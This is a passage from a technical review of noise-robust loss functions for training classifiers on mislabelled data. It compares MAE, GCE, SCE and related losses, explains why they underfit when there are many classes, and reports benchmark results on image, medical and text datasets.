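| NCE + RCE | 79.93% | 77.78% | 68.54% | 46.40% |
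| NCE + NNCE (active negative) | 81.05% | 77.97% | 70.27% | 51.50% |
| NCE + −log(p + a) | 82.33% | 79.16% | 72.48% | 57.55% |

On CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise, the newer designs are about 2.4 points more accurate than NCE + RCE. On CIFAR-100 they are 11 points more accurate, and they no longer reduce accuracy on clean labels.

### Losses from univariate base functions

Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, build losses for many classes from a function of one variable, in two ways. The first, target separation, subtracts a share of the other labels' losses:

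L(y) − a · [sum of L(k) over the other labels]

The result is symmetric for any L when a = 1/(K − 1). Up to scale, the result is then the symmetric part of the loss that Lemire Paquin and colleagues derived. With other values of a, it can be asymmetric.

The second construction, binary reduction, compares the labelled class with each other class i. It computes p/(p + pᵢ), the probability of the labelled class if these two were the only options, then applies a two-class loss and averages the results over i. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.705 for "cat", 0.259 for "dog" and 0.035 for "truck", the probability of "cat" is 0.731 against "dog" and 0.953 against "truck". If the two-class loss is one minus this probability, the loss is 0.16 for the label "cat", 0.43 for "dog" and 0.92 for "truck". These add up to 1.5, as they would for any other prediction, so the loss is symmetric.

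Hu and Ma compare pairs because they conjecture that when a network memorises a wrong label through some accidental feature, the probabilities of other irrelevant classes often rise too. When p is small, p/(p + pᵢ) falls sharply as pᵢ rises from zero, so the loss discourages raising a wrong label's probability in this way. In their tests on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain human labelling errors, combining the two constructions gave higher accuracy than either alone. They describe the results as competitive with or better than earlier robust losses.

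### How much of the gain is real, and for which classes

Differences of a point or two between the newest losses are hard to interpret because the baselines vary by more than that. At 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, with an eight-layer network, GCE reached 72.0% accuracy for Ma and colleagues, 68.0% for Wang, Liu and colleagues, 76.3% for Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 68.6% for Ye and colleagues and 68.2% for Hu and Ma. NCE + RCE varied much less, from 79.6% to 79.9% across all five. The newest losses beat it by 1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at this noise rate, so their advantage is probably real but small. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 5 to 11 points is well outside this variation.

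The results tables in these papers give only one accuracy for the whole test set, so they do not show whether the gains come from cats or frogs. The plots by Ye and colleagues show how often the network predicts each class, but a network can predict the right number of cats while choosing the wrong images. The overall accuracy still limits how much the hard classes could have lost. In the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the accuracy of NCE combined with −log(p + a) fell from 91.75% on clean CIFAR-10 labels to 87.73% at 40% uniform noise. If the whole drop came from bird, cat, deer and dog and no other class changed, those four would have lost an average of 10 points each, half the shortfall of up to 20 points that cross-entropy left for bird and cat in 2019.

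## Why robust losses fail to learn when there are many classes

MAE has a full robustness guarantee under uniform noise, yet it barely learns CIFAR-100 even when every label is correct. Ou and Zhang trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, using clean labels and several losses, and averaged three runs for each.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
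|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.96% | 99.97% | 71.02% |
| SCE | 93.20% | 99.97% | 71.11% |
| GCE, q = 0.3 | 92.78% | 99.90% | 70.14% |
| NCE + MAE | 92.35% | 92.30% | 68.28% |
| NCE | 91.17% | 31.64% | 29.67% |
| MAE | 91.93% | 10.32% | 9.85% |

With ten classes, all the losses finish within about two points of one another. With 100 classes, MAE is 61 points behind cross-entropy. The network trained with MAE gets only a tenth of its training images right (see the training column), so it is underfitting. The same network fits nearly all of them when trained with cross-entropy, so it is large enough to learn them.

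Longer training only partly helps. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a residual network on clean CIFAR-100 labels with MAE for 2,000 epochs, and its test accuracy peaked at 38.29%. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven epochs. Ma and colleagues found that MAE still underfit CIFAR-100 when they changed the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay and the number of epochs.

### The weight of an example at the start

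With K classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability p of about 1/K. The table shows the example weight that each loss assigns at that probability. The MAE weight is p(1 − p), omitting the constant factor of 2, and the SCE weight uses the CIFAR-10 settings.

| Classes | Cross-entropy | SCE | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
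| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.0079 | 0.001 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of classes cuts MAE's starting weight by a factor of about ten. The weight grows with p, but p rises slowly because the weight is small. Training schedules also lower the learning rate, which can reach zero before the network has made much progress.

Multiplying the loss by a large constant enlarges the later weights as well as the starting ones. MAE's weight peaks at 0.25, when p is 0.5, which is about 3 times the starting weight with ten classes, 25 times with 100 and 250 times with 1,000. A learning rate high enough for the first steps on 1,000 classes would therefore be far too high once the network began to learn. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) tried multiplying MAE by a constant and report in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* that it did not work.

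The choice of optimiser may explain why MAE reached 38% in one experiment and 10% in the other. Zhang and Sabuncu used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so partly compensates when all the gradients are small. Ou and Zhang used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not make this correction. The length of training also differed, and neither experiment isolates the optimiser's effect.

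### The margin formula

The estimate of 1/K assumes that an untrained network gives every class the same score, whereas real starting scores scatter. Ou and Zhang account for this with a margin, Δ, which compares the labelled class's logit with all the others:

Δ = (logit of the labelled class) − log Σ exp(zₖ), summed over the other classes

The labelled-class probability is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). A margin of 0 gives p = 0.5, and the cat photograph with p = 0.705 has a margin of 0.87. For any loss that depends only on p, the margin alone determines the example weight.

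Suppose that the starting logits are independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The exponential of one such logit averages e^(μ + σ²/2), so the sum over the other K − 1 classes averages K − 1 times that. Taking the logarithm gives log(K − 1) + μ + σ²/2. The labelled logit averages μ, which cancels, and a small correction remains because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average:

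average starting Δ ≈ −log(K − 1) − σ²/2 + (e^(σ²) − 1)/(2(K − 1))

With σ = 1, which is typical of standard initialisation, the formula gives a margin of −2.6 for 10 classes, −5.1 for 100 and −7.4 for 1,000. These correspond to p = 0.07, 0.006 and 0.0006, somewhat below 1/K. Ou and Zhang found that the average predicted margins agreed with those of real untrained networks.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) reach the same diagnosis with a different method in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*. They calculate the average gradient on the labelled logit at each of its possible values, while the other logits vary at random, and compare this curve with the bell curve of starting logits, which is the same for any number of classes. With 10 classes, the logits for which MAE has a sizeable gradient overlap well with the bell curve. With 100 classes the overlap is much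 smaller, and with 1,000 it almost disappears for the bounded losses they examined.

The margin formula shows how fast the two regions move apart as the number of classes K grows. MAE's weight peaks at a margin of 0, which requires a labelled logit of about log(K − 1) + 0.5. That is 2.7 for 10 classes and 5.1 for 100. If starting logits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, about one in 300 exceeds 2.7, but only one in six million exceeds 5.1. The logits of the other classes cannot make up for this. Staats and colleagues point out that with 100 classes, each wrong class starts with a probability of about 0.01, which is already close to its target of 0, so its gradient is small too.

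### Rival explanations

Zhang and Sabuncu attribute MAE's difficulties to its failure to emphasize hard examples. They argue that without the factor 1/p in cross-entropy's slope, the randomness of training makes learning difficult. MAE's starting weight is so small because it lacks this factor. But MAE also lacks the factor with ten classes, where it came within about a point of cross-entropy in Ou and Zhang's runs.

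Wang, Hua and colleagues blame the small variance of MAE's weights. They define an example's weight as the total size of its gradient over all the logits, which for MAE is 4p(1 − p). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of this weight is 0.09, compared with 0.33 for cross-entropy. They conclude that informative examples do not stand out enough. Their remedy, IMAE, replaces the weight with exp(Tp(1 − p)), which has a variance of 4.55 at T = 8. They tested IMAE on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, using a 56-layer network.

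| Loss | Clean training examples fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.2% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| MAE | 74.3% | 8.1% | 66.9% |
| IMAE | 93.1% | 6.5% | 81.5% |

IMAE clearly fixed the underfitting, but the experiment does not show that variance was the cause, because IMAE also changes the weight from 0 to 1 when p is close to 0 or 1, so no example stops contributing. The variance of 0.09 is the same for any number of classes, so it cannot explain why MAE learns ten classes but not 100. Ou and Zhang add that the explanation relies on telling clean examples from mislabelled ones, yet MAE also underfits when every label is clean.

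Ma and colleagues' split between active and passive losses depends on how one writes the loss, as the previous section explained. Ou and Zhang explain the success of NCE + MAE differently. On CIFAR-100, NCE's updates are largest at the start and shrink quickly, partly because its denominator grows as the network becomes confident. MAE's updates are negligible at the start and peak later. Each loss therefore drives learning while the other's updates are small, which would explain why the pair reaches 68% accuracy when NCE alone reaches 30% and MAE 10%.

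The evidence for vanishing weights is stronger. Ou and Zhang measured the average size of the updates over a whole run and found that it was about 300 times smaller with MAE than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, but only 11 times smaller on CIFAR-10. They also trained with two asymmetric losses, AUL and AGCE, whose settings determine which examples get high weight. On CIFAR-100, the losses reached 8.7% and 3.8% accuracy with settings that gave untrained examples almost no weight, and the same losses reached 59.6% and 51.3% with better settings. Update size does not fully predict accuracy, since AUL did better than AGCE with average updates less than a quarter as large.

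### Rescaling the weight function

If the starting weight is the cause, raising it should restore learning. Ou and Zhang tried two ways to raise it, both of which change the margin before calculating the weight. Let m be the size of the average starting margin, 5.1 for CIFAR-100, and let τ be a number the researcher chooses.

- **Scaling** replaces Δ with Δ · τ/m.
- **Shifting** replaces Δ with Δ + m − τ.

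Both turn a starting margin of −m into −τ, so the starting weight no longer depends on the number of classes. Their weights differ afterwards, as the values for m = 5.1 and τ = 2 show.

| p of the label | Margin | MAE | Shifted MAE | Scaled MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 0.006 (start) | −5.1 | 0.006 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.18 |

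Shifting moves the curve to the left, so the weight fades while the network still has much to learn about an example. Scaling stretches the curve and keeps the weight high. Ou and Zhang suggest that this is why scaling did better in almost every test. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, with the cross-entropy figures from an earlier paper.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | MAE | Shifted MAE | Scaled MAE |
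|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.33% | 3.69% | 68.57% | 70.97% |
| 40% uniform | 39.92% | 1.29% | 49.95% | 60.57% |
| 80% uniform | 7.59% | 1.00% | 13.10% | 24.44% |
| Class-dependent, rate 40% | 40.17% | 2.53% | 39.83% | 44.48% |

Unmodified MAE scored 3.69% on clean labels here and 9.85% in the first comparison. Ou and Zhang do not explain the difference, but MAE failed both times. Scaled MAE matched cross-entropy on clean labels without a second loss term and without giving the hardest examples the most weight, which is the best evidence against both of those explanations.

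Scaled MAE also gives a label at p = 0.0003 more than 100 times the weight it has under plain MAE, so wrong labels regain some influence. A larger τ reduces that influence, and Ou and Zhang raised τ from 2.0 on clean labels to 3.0 at 60% uniform noise. They tuned τ separately for each type and rate of noise, which is harder when the noise rate is unknown.

They repeated the test on parts of WebVision, with one run per setting.

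| Classes | Cross-entropy | MAE | Shifted MAE | Scaled MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.40% | 3.68% | 60.76% | 66.72% |
| 200 | 70.26% | 0.50% | 59.31% | 71.92% |
| 400 | 70.16% | 0.25% | 47.32% | 71.87% |

With 200 and 400 classes, MAE scored the same as random guessing. As the number of classes grew, scaled MAE continued to perform well, while shifted MAE performed worse.

### Logit bias

Staats and colleagues leave the loss alone and change its input. During training they add a constant, ε, to the logit of the labelled class before applying softmax, and at test time they remove it. They choose ε so that an untrained network gives its labels an average probability of C:

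average of exp(zᵧ + ε) / [exp(zᵧ + ε) + Σ exp(zₖ) over the other classes] = C

Here zᵧ is the logit of the labelled class. The paper sets C to 0.15 for MAE, draws random logits from a normal distribution and solves the equation numerically for ε. The solution is 0.5 for 10 classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000. Ignoring the spread of the logits gives the formula ε = log[(K − 1) · C/(1 − C)], which produces nearly the same values.

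Adding ε to the labelled logit raises the margin by ε, so MAE with a logit bias is the same as Ou and Zhang's shifted MAE. A bias of 3.0 on 100 classes corresponds to τ = 2.1, close to the 2.0 they chose for clean labels. The CIFAR-100 results, averaged over five runs, show the drawbacks of a larger bias.

| Loss | Clean | 40% uniform | 60% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.88% | 46.46% | 24.69% |
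| MAE | 6.84% | 2.54% | 1.67% |
| MAE, ε = 1.5 | 74.81% | 55.71% | 35.51% |
| MAE, ε = 3.0 | 76.49% | 44.20% | 26.45% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 73.90% | 61.15% | 41.52% |

The calculated bias of 3.0 gave the best accuracy on clean labels but removed nearly all the protection against wrong labels. Halving the bias lowered accuracy on clean labels by less than two points and raised it at 40% noise by more than 11. Staats and colleagues acknowledge that their equation tends to overestimate the bias.

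Staats and colleagues ran their main test on all 1,000 classes of WebVision, with about a million images and a 101-layer network. GCE with q = 0.7 reached 13.28% accuracy, NCE + AGCE 7.48%, and a combination of MAE with another normalised loss 1.04%, although all three had resisted noise on CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy reached 62.55%. MAE with a fixed bias of 5.2 reached only 58.72%, but its top-five accuracy matched that of cross-entropy. The network is underconfident once the bias is removed, because an example with p = 0.9 during training has a true margin of only −3.0, which means p = 0.05. Staats and colleagues therefore lowered the bias in steps from 5.2 to 2.3 and repeated the cycle after each cut in the learning rate, which raised MAE to 62.70%.

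For losses with adjustable settings, they skipped the bias and recalculated the settings so that the starting gradient on 1,000 classes matched the one on 100. For GCE, this means lowering q from 0.7 to 0.48, which keeps the starting example weight p^q(1 − p) at about 0.04. GCE then reached 64.85%, the best result in the comparison, without a search over q.

This rule does not carry over reliably to other networks. In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, Shitara and Ochiai (2026) trained networks to recognise 2,731 signs from video. Matching the same starting weight there would require a q of about 0.41. On one network with 20% uniform noise, q = 0.4 was the best value they tried, reaching 54.3% accuracy compared with 35.4% for cross-entropy. On a second network, q = 0.4 failed to converge, so they used 0.1. These were single runs, and repeated runs with identical settings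 differed by up to 9.4 points.

Their results also show that a tiny starting weight does not always prevent learning. With q = 0.7, the starting weight is about 1/250 of cross-entropy's, yet the first network lost only four points of accuracy on clean labels. SCE with the CIFAR-10 settings trained successfully on all three networks at every noise rate, as expected, since its starting weight never falls below 0.1. But SCE with α = 6 and β = 1 scored below 0.2%. Its starting weight is six times cross-entropy's, so that failure must have another cause, perhaps updates that were too large.

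### Hard examples and unlearned classes

With ten classes, p = 0.01 is a tenth of chance level, which is some evidence that the label is wrong. With 100 classes, p = 0.01 is chance level, where every correct label starts. Plain MAE gives the label the same weight in both cases. Shifting, scaling and logit bias all correct for this by measuring p relative to its starting level, but like plain MAE, they cannot distinguish a wrong label from a hard example.

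*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes losses whose gradient is zero, or even reversed, for examples with low p, because these are likely to be mislabelled. Such a loss may also discard correctly labelled videos, such as Shitara and Ochiai's example of a sign that differs from another only in handshape, movement or location.

Suppose that a network trained on 100 classes assigns probability 0.02 to an image's label. MAE gives the image a weight of 0.02, which rises to 0.08 with a logit bias of 1.5 and to 0.21 with a bias of 3.0, close to the maximum of 0.25. The largest bias helps a hard class most if the label is right, but does the most damage if it is wrong. Settings that let a network learn 100 classes can also let it memorise wrong labels. In Hu and Ma's CIFAR-100 plots, test accuracy for GCE and for NCE + AUL rises quickly under several kinds of noise, then stalls or falls late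 in training.

Little is known about which classes go unlearned. An accuracy of 9.85% on CIFAR-100 could mean that the network learned about 14 classes as well as cross-entropy does and missed the other 86, or that it learned all 100 very badly. The weight formula makes the first explanation more likely, because a class that happens to gain probability early also gains weight, while the others stay where they are. None of these experiments reports the per-class accuracies that would settle the question. Shitara and Ochiai list per-class accuracy and confusion between similar signs as future work.

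The clearest evidence comes from DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes of very unequal size. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) trained networks on it with clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 73.2% accuracy, while MAE, GCE and truncated GCE all reached about 66.9% by predicting the same class for every image. Seven classes are too few for the starting weight to vanish, so the imbalance is a more likely cause. Before a network can tell the lesions apart, training on the large class raises that class's probability and lowers the probability of every rare class. Cross-entropy then gives the rare examples a weight close to 1, which counteracts this, whereas MAE and GCE give them less and less weight.

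## How much the loss matters on real label errors and under other training settings

A network trained with the same loss can resist wrong labels in one experiment and memorise them in another. The learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, which researchers choose separately from the loss, all affect how much the network learns before it memorises the mislabelled examples. Changing these settings can affect accuracy as much as replacing cross-entropy does.

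### Learning rate and training length

In one experiment on MNIST with uniform noise, Ou and Zhang kept the learning rate constant, instead of lowering it towards zero as usual, and trained for much longer than normal. MAE eventually fitted the wrong labels, as cross-entropy did. The example weights may explain this. If 600 clean examples have reached p = 0.99 while 400 mislabelled ones are still at p = 0.02, MAE gives the clean examples a total weight of about 12 and the mislabelled ones about 16. Both totals are small, but with a constant learning rate the network keeps moving towards the wrong labels. An ordinary schedule lowers the learning rate before this has much effect.

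In a second experiment they trained with cross-entropy at several fixed learning rates. At some rates the network memorised the wrong labels, but both a higher and a lower rate made it robust. They attribute the higher rate's effect to large steps making the updates noisier, which acts as regularisation. A lower rate slows learning, so the clean examples keep their weight for longer. This seems only to delay memorisation, since a small step size doesn't prevent it if training continues. The results are training curves on one easy dataset, so they show that the learning rate can determine whether the network memorises wrong labels, but not which rate to use elsewhere.

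The learning-rate schedule also matters on harder images. Liu and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with their own method and 80% uniform noise. Changing only the schedule, from sudden cuts to a smooth cosine decay, raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.7%. At 20% noise, the same change added one percentage point.

### The same loss with different weight decay

Wang and colleagues in 2019, and Ma and colleagues in a 2020 rerun, trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 120 epochs, randomly shifting and flipping the images. Their accuracies are almost the same with clean labels but 18 points apart with 40% uniform label noise.

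| Experiment | Initial learning rate | Schedule | Weight decay | Clean labels | 40% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.1 | two tenfold cuts | 0.005 | 89.26% | 78.70% |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.01 | cosine | 0.0001 | 90.36% | 60.28% |

The most obvious explanation is weight decay, because a network that fits thousands of individual errors generally needs larger weights than one that learns only the common pattern. Wang and colleagues used a decay fifty times stronger. An experimenter tuning on clean labels would have had no reason to prefer either strength.

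However, heavier decay does not always help. On MNIST, both groups trained a four-layer network for 50 epochs, and Wang and colleagues again used the stronger decay (0.005 against 0.001) and the higher learning rate. At 40% uniform noise, cross-entropy reached 69.6% in their experiment and 94.2% in the rerun. Both comparisons changed several settings at once, so neither isolates the effect of weight decay. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used the lighter decay with an 18-layer network and got 67.9% on CIFAR-10 at a nominal noise rate of 40%. The paper's noise rule sometimes redraws the correct label, so only about 36% of the labels were wrong.

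This affects the claim that under-learning hard classes lowers accuracy more than overfitting does. In the rerun, noise lowered overall accuracy by 30 points. If only bird, cat, deer and dog had lost accuracy, each would have had to drop by 75 points, to about the level of guessing. The easy classes must therefore have lost a lot of accuracy too, presumably through memorisation. In the main 2019 comparison, overall accuracy fell by 10.6 points, and four weak classes could account for a much larger share of that drop.

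Wang and colleagues recorded the 2019 class-by-class plots under a third setting, with the same lighter decay and lower learning rate as the rerun but with sudden cuts in the learning rate. Even cat, one of the two worst classes, ended near 60%, so the average over all classes must have been well above the rerun's 60.3%. The learning-rate schedule is the most visible remaining difference between the two. How much a network overfits easy classes and under-learns hard ones therefore depends on the training settings, and the 2019 plots show the balance for only one of them.

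### A loss that changes during training

If the best weighting depends on the stage of training, the loss can also follow a schedule. Li, Xia and colleagues use generalised cross-entropy (GCE) and raise q steadily during training, from 0.6 to 1.5 on CIFAR-100, which takes it past the usual limit of 1. GCE weights each example by p^q(1 − p), so at q = 0.6 a clean example at p = 0.9 and a mislabelled one at p = 0.02 both have a weight of 0.094. At q = 1.5, the clean example's weight is 0.085 and the mislabelled one's is 0.003. Because a high q can leave the network underfitted, they also add a term once q passes 1 that raises the probability of the network's top predicted class.

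On CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, this dynamic loss reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for ordinary GCE and 25.0% for cross-entropy. It was also less sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10 with 40% example-dependent noise, moving GCE's q between 0.85 and 0.95 changed accuracy by 8 points, while an equal change in the dynamic loss's starting value changed it by about one point. The dynamic loss did not solve the problem of plausible wrong labels. When the standard flips relabelled 40% of the images in the affected CIFAR-10 classes, it reached 73.3%, compared with 75.0% for cross-entropy.

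### Human errors on CIFAR

A robust loss can improve accuracy less when the label errors are human than when the noise is uniform. The next table gives the accuracy of Ou and Zhang's eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, calculated from their clean-label accuracies and the drops in accuracy they report. Each figure is the best of five runs.

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% uniform noise | Human errors, 40% wrong |
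|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.6% | 58.7% | 62.1% |
| GCE | 90.4% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) | 89.9% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| MAE | 89.3% | 84.9% | 78.9% |

Cross-entropy did slightly better on the human errors than on uniform noise, while MAE and SCE did worse. MAE's advantage over cross-entropy shrank from 26 to 17 points, and SCE's from 21 to 12, probably because both losses give plausible wrong labels a high weight. MAE's advantage is still large, but this is the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. The gain would be smaller on a dataset with ordinary annotation, which would contain fewer errors.

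On CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are wrong, plain MAE failed as it does on clean labels, with 2.1% accuracy. The rescaled version reached 54.7%, six points lower than with uniform noise at the same rate.

### Photographs from the web

Differences between losses shrink further on datasets with natural errors and moderate noise rates. Li, Xia and colleagues compared losses on Animal-10N, which has ten classes of animal photographs with about 8% of labels wrong, and on the first 50 classes of WebVision, where about 20% are wrong.

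| Loss | Animal-10N | WebVision, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.60% | 64.04% |
| SCE | 81.62% | 65.60% |
| NCE + RCE | 80.92% | 64.64% |
| Dynamic GCE with the extra term | 82.66% | 70.04% |

On Animal-10N, the best and worst losses differ by two points. Li, Xia and colleagues attribute the small margins on both datasets to the low noise rates. This is plausible, although their loss beat cross-entropy by six points on WebVision. They report one figure per loss and don't give the spread between runs.

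Ma and colleagues had trained the same type of network on the same 50 classes but tested it on ImageNet photographs. SCE beat cross-entropy by 2.9 points and NCE + RCE beat it by 3.8, but GCE scored 5.2 points below it (53.7% against 58.9%). With the standard setting of q = 0.7 and 50 classes, GCE weights examples by about 0.06 relative to cross-entropy at the start of training, so slow learning is a likely reason for its lower accuracy.

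### Medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, published in December 2025, compares cross-entropy with ten methods for noisy labels, SCE among them. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 three times per setting. Three of their datasets contain natural errors:

- DRTiD has 3,100 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Community health workers supplied the training labels and a panel of experts the correct ones.
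- Kaggle DR+ uses the same scale for a much larger collection, which ophthalmologists later relabelled.
- CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports. Eight radiologists labelled the test images. The researchers kept five conditions and dropped training images that showed more than one.

The papers report accuracy in three ways: at the epoch with the best test accuracy, at the epoch with the best accuracy on a held-out part of the noisy data, and averaged over the last epochs. Only the second gives practitioners a way to choose a stopping point.

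| Dataset | Loss | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy data | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | Cross-entropy | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| DRTiD | SCE | 58.9% | 55.1% | 56.0% |
| Kaggle DR+ | Cross-entropy | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Kaggle DR+ | SCE | 66.1% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| CheXpert | Cross-entropy | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |
| CheXpert | SCE | 49.0% | 38.2% | 40.5% |

On DRTiD, cross-entropy lost 15 points between its best epoch and the end of training, while SCE lost only three and finished almost ten points ahead. But cross-entropy beat SCE by four points when it was stopped at the epoch chosen on noisy data. Early stopping helped more than changing the loss, and it required no correct labels. On Kaggle DR+, the final difference of 0.3 points is within the variation between runs. SCE was ahead on all three measures only on CheXpert.

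SCE did not reliably prevent late memorisation either. On blood-cell images from BloodMNIST with 50% added example-dependent noise, SCE peaked at 86.8% and cross-entropy at 75.2%, but by the last epochs SCE had fallen to 51.0% and cross-entropy to 63.8%. Each method used the optimiser and learning rate recommended in its original paper, so the settings may explain part of these differences.

The per-class results give mixed support to the idea that SCE improves accuracy on hard classes. On DRTiD, SCE was more accurate than cross-entropy on every grade except one. On Kaggle DR+, it was more accurate only on healthy eyes and less accurate on all four grades of disease. On CheXpert, it was more accurate only on the largest class. In those two datasets, SCE improved accuracy on a common class and reduced it on the rarer ones, the reverse of the 2019 result on CIFAR-10. The classes in CIFAR-10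 are equal in size, whereas rare medical classes start with few examples and a low predicted probability. SCE gives such examples less weight relative to the rest than cross-entropy does.

### Confusable labels in text

Language models now write many training labels, and they tend to confuse similar categories. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the effect of such errors. They fine-tuned Laya, a classifier built on a pretrained text encoder with about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives each option a probability. A language model had written all 2,818 training rows and the 1,065 test items, and a second pass had removed rows where its answer differed from the first.

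Khan and Misri then replaced some training labels. For uniform noise, they picked the new label at random from the other options. For confusable-pair noise, each option had one fixed replacement, the wrong option to which models trained on the original labels gave the most probability. For example, mislabeled login questions might always be labeled as password questions.

| Wrong training labels | Test accuracy | Change |
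|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | |
| 10%, uniform | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20%, uniform | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40%, uniform | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20%, confusable pairs | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

A straight-line fit to these results gives a drop of 2.0 points for every 10% of uniform noise and 3.7 points for every 10% of confusable-pair noise. The uniform-noise figure overstates the harm of light noise, since 10% had no detectable effect. The confusable-pair figure comes from a single run, and it could be too high because Khan and Misri identified the confusable partners from the test items.

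The difference between the two kinds of noise is what we would expect from the flattening of the labels. With twelve options and 20% uniform noise, a clear message keeps its right label 80% of the time and receives each wrong one about 2% of the time, so the right label leads by 78 points. When all the errors go to one partner, the lead is 60 points, and it is smaller still for a message that already resembles the partner. Khan and Misri did not test a fixed partner chosen at random, so their runs cannot show whether the damage comes from the errors all going to one option or from that option being similar to the right one.

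The first messages to be misclassified were those that the clean model had classified correctly but with the least confidence, which matches the account that hard examples have the smallest lead to lose. Fine-tuning lasted only four epochs, which may have limited memorisation, as short training did for the pretrained vision transformer in its first few epochs. A simple classifier based on word and letter counts lost 19.5 points at 40% uniform noise, more than twice as much as Laya.

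To estimate the errors already in such data, Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label the test items. It disagreed with the given label on 3.5% of them. In about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions (16 of 33), it chose the confusable partner, so the partner rule imitates some real errors fairly well. At a 3.5% error rate, the expected drop is between 0.1 points, if the errors are uniform, and 1.3 points, if they all go to partners. Khan and Misri did not compare losses, but a robust loss could recover little more than that here.

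### Early-learning regularisation

Other remedies keep cross-entropy and add something to it, or change the data it receives. The extra term that Liu and colleagues add rewards agreement between the current prediction and a target t, the running average of the network's past predictions for the same example:

loss = −log p + λ · log(1 − Σₖ pₖtₖ)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. On logit c it adds λ times the following to the gradient:

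gₖ₌c = p_c / (1 − Σₖ pₖtₖ) · Σₖ (tₖ − t_c) pₖ

In a two-class example, a network gives a cat photograph labelled "dog" a probability of 0.9 for cat. The extra term's target is 1 for cat and 0 for dog. Cross-entropy's gradient is 0.9 on the cat logit and −0.9 on the dog logit, which pushes the network towards the wrong label. The extra term's gradient on the same logits is −0.9λ and 0.9λ, so the two gradients cancel at λ = 1, and a larger λ moves the network back towards "cat". If the photograph is labelled correctly, cross-entropy's gradient on the cat logit is only −0.1, and the extra term with λ = 1 brings the total to −1.0. Clean examples therefore keep their influence after the network has learned them. Real targets stay somewhat below 1, which weakens both effects.

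By the same arithmetic, the extra term can hurt hard classes. If the early network mistook a cat for a dog, the target gives "dog" more weight, and the term works against the correct label.

The next table compares the methods at a noise rate of 40%, with a 34-layer network. "Forward" is the noise-matrix correction described below. Liu and colleagues took the figures for cross-entropy, GCE and Forward from Zhang and Sabuncu and ran SCE themselves.

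| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, class-dependent | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| GCE | 87.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| SCE | 87.1% | 82.5% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 83.3% | 83.6% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 89.2% | 90.1% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

Early-learning regularisation gained most under class-dependent noise, where bounded losses are weakest. On Clothing1M it reached 72.9%, compared with 71.0% for SCE and 69.1% for cross-entropy. The 69.3% for SCE on CIFAR-100 is hard to reconcile with other experiments. Li, Xia and colleagues got 43.1% from SCE at the same rate of class-dependent noise, slightly below cross-entropy. Their 18-layer network and different training settings must explain some of this gap, but the gap is larger than most differences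 between losses.

### Correcting with an estimated noise matrix

Forward correction, which Patrini and colleagues introduced, multiplies the predicted probabilities by the noise transition matrix before applying cross-entropy. Suppose 40% of cats and dogs receive each other's label, and the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.98 for cat and 0.02 for dog. The corrected probability of the label "dog" is 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 0.40. If the photograph is mislabeled "dog", the correction reduces that label's weight in the gradient from 0.98 to about 0.01.

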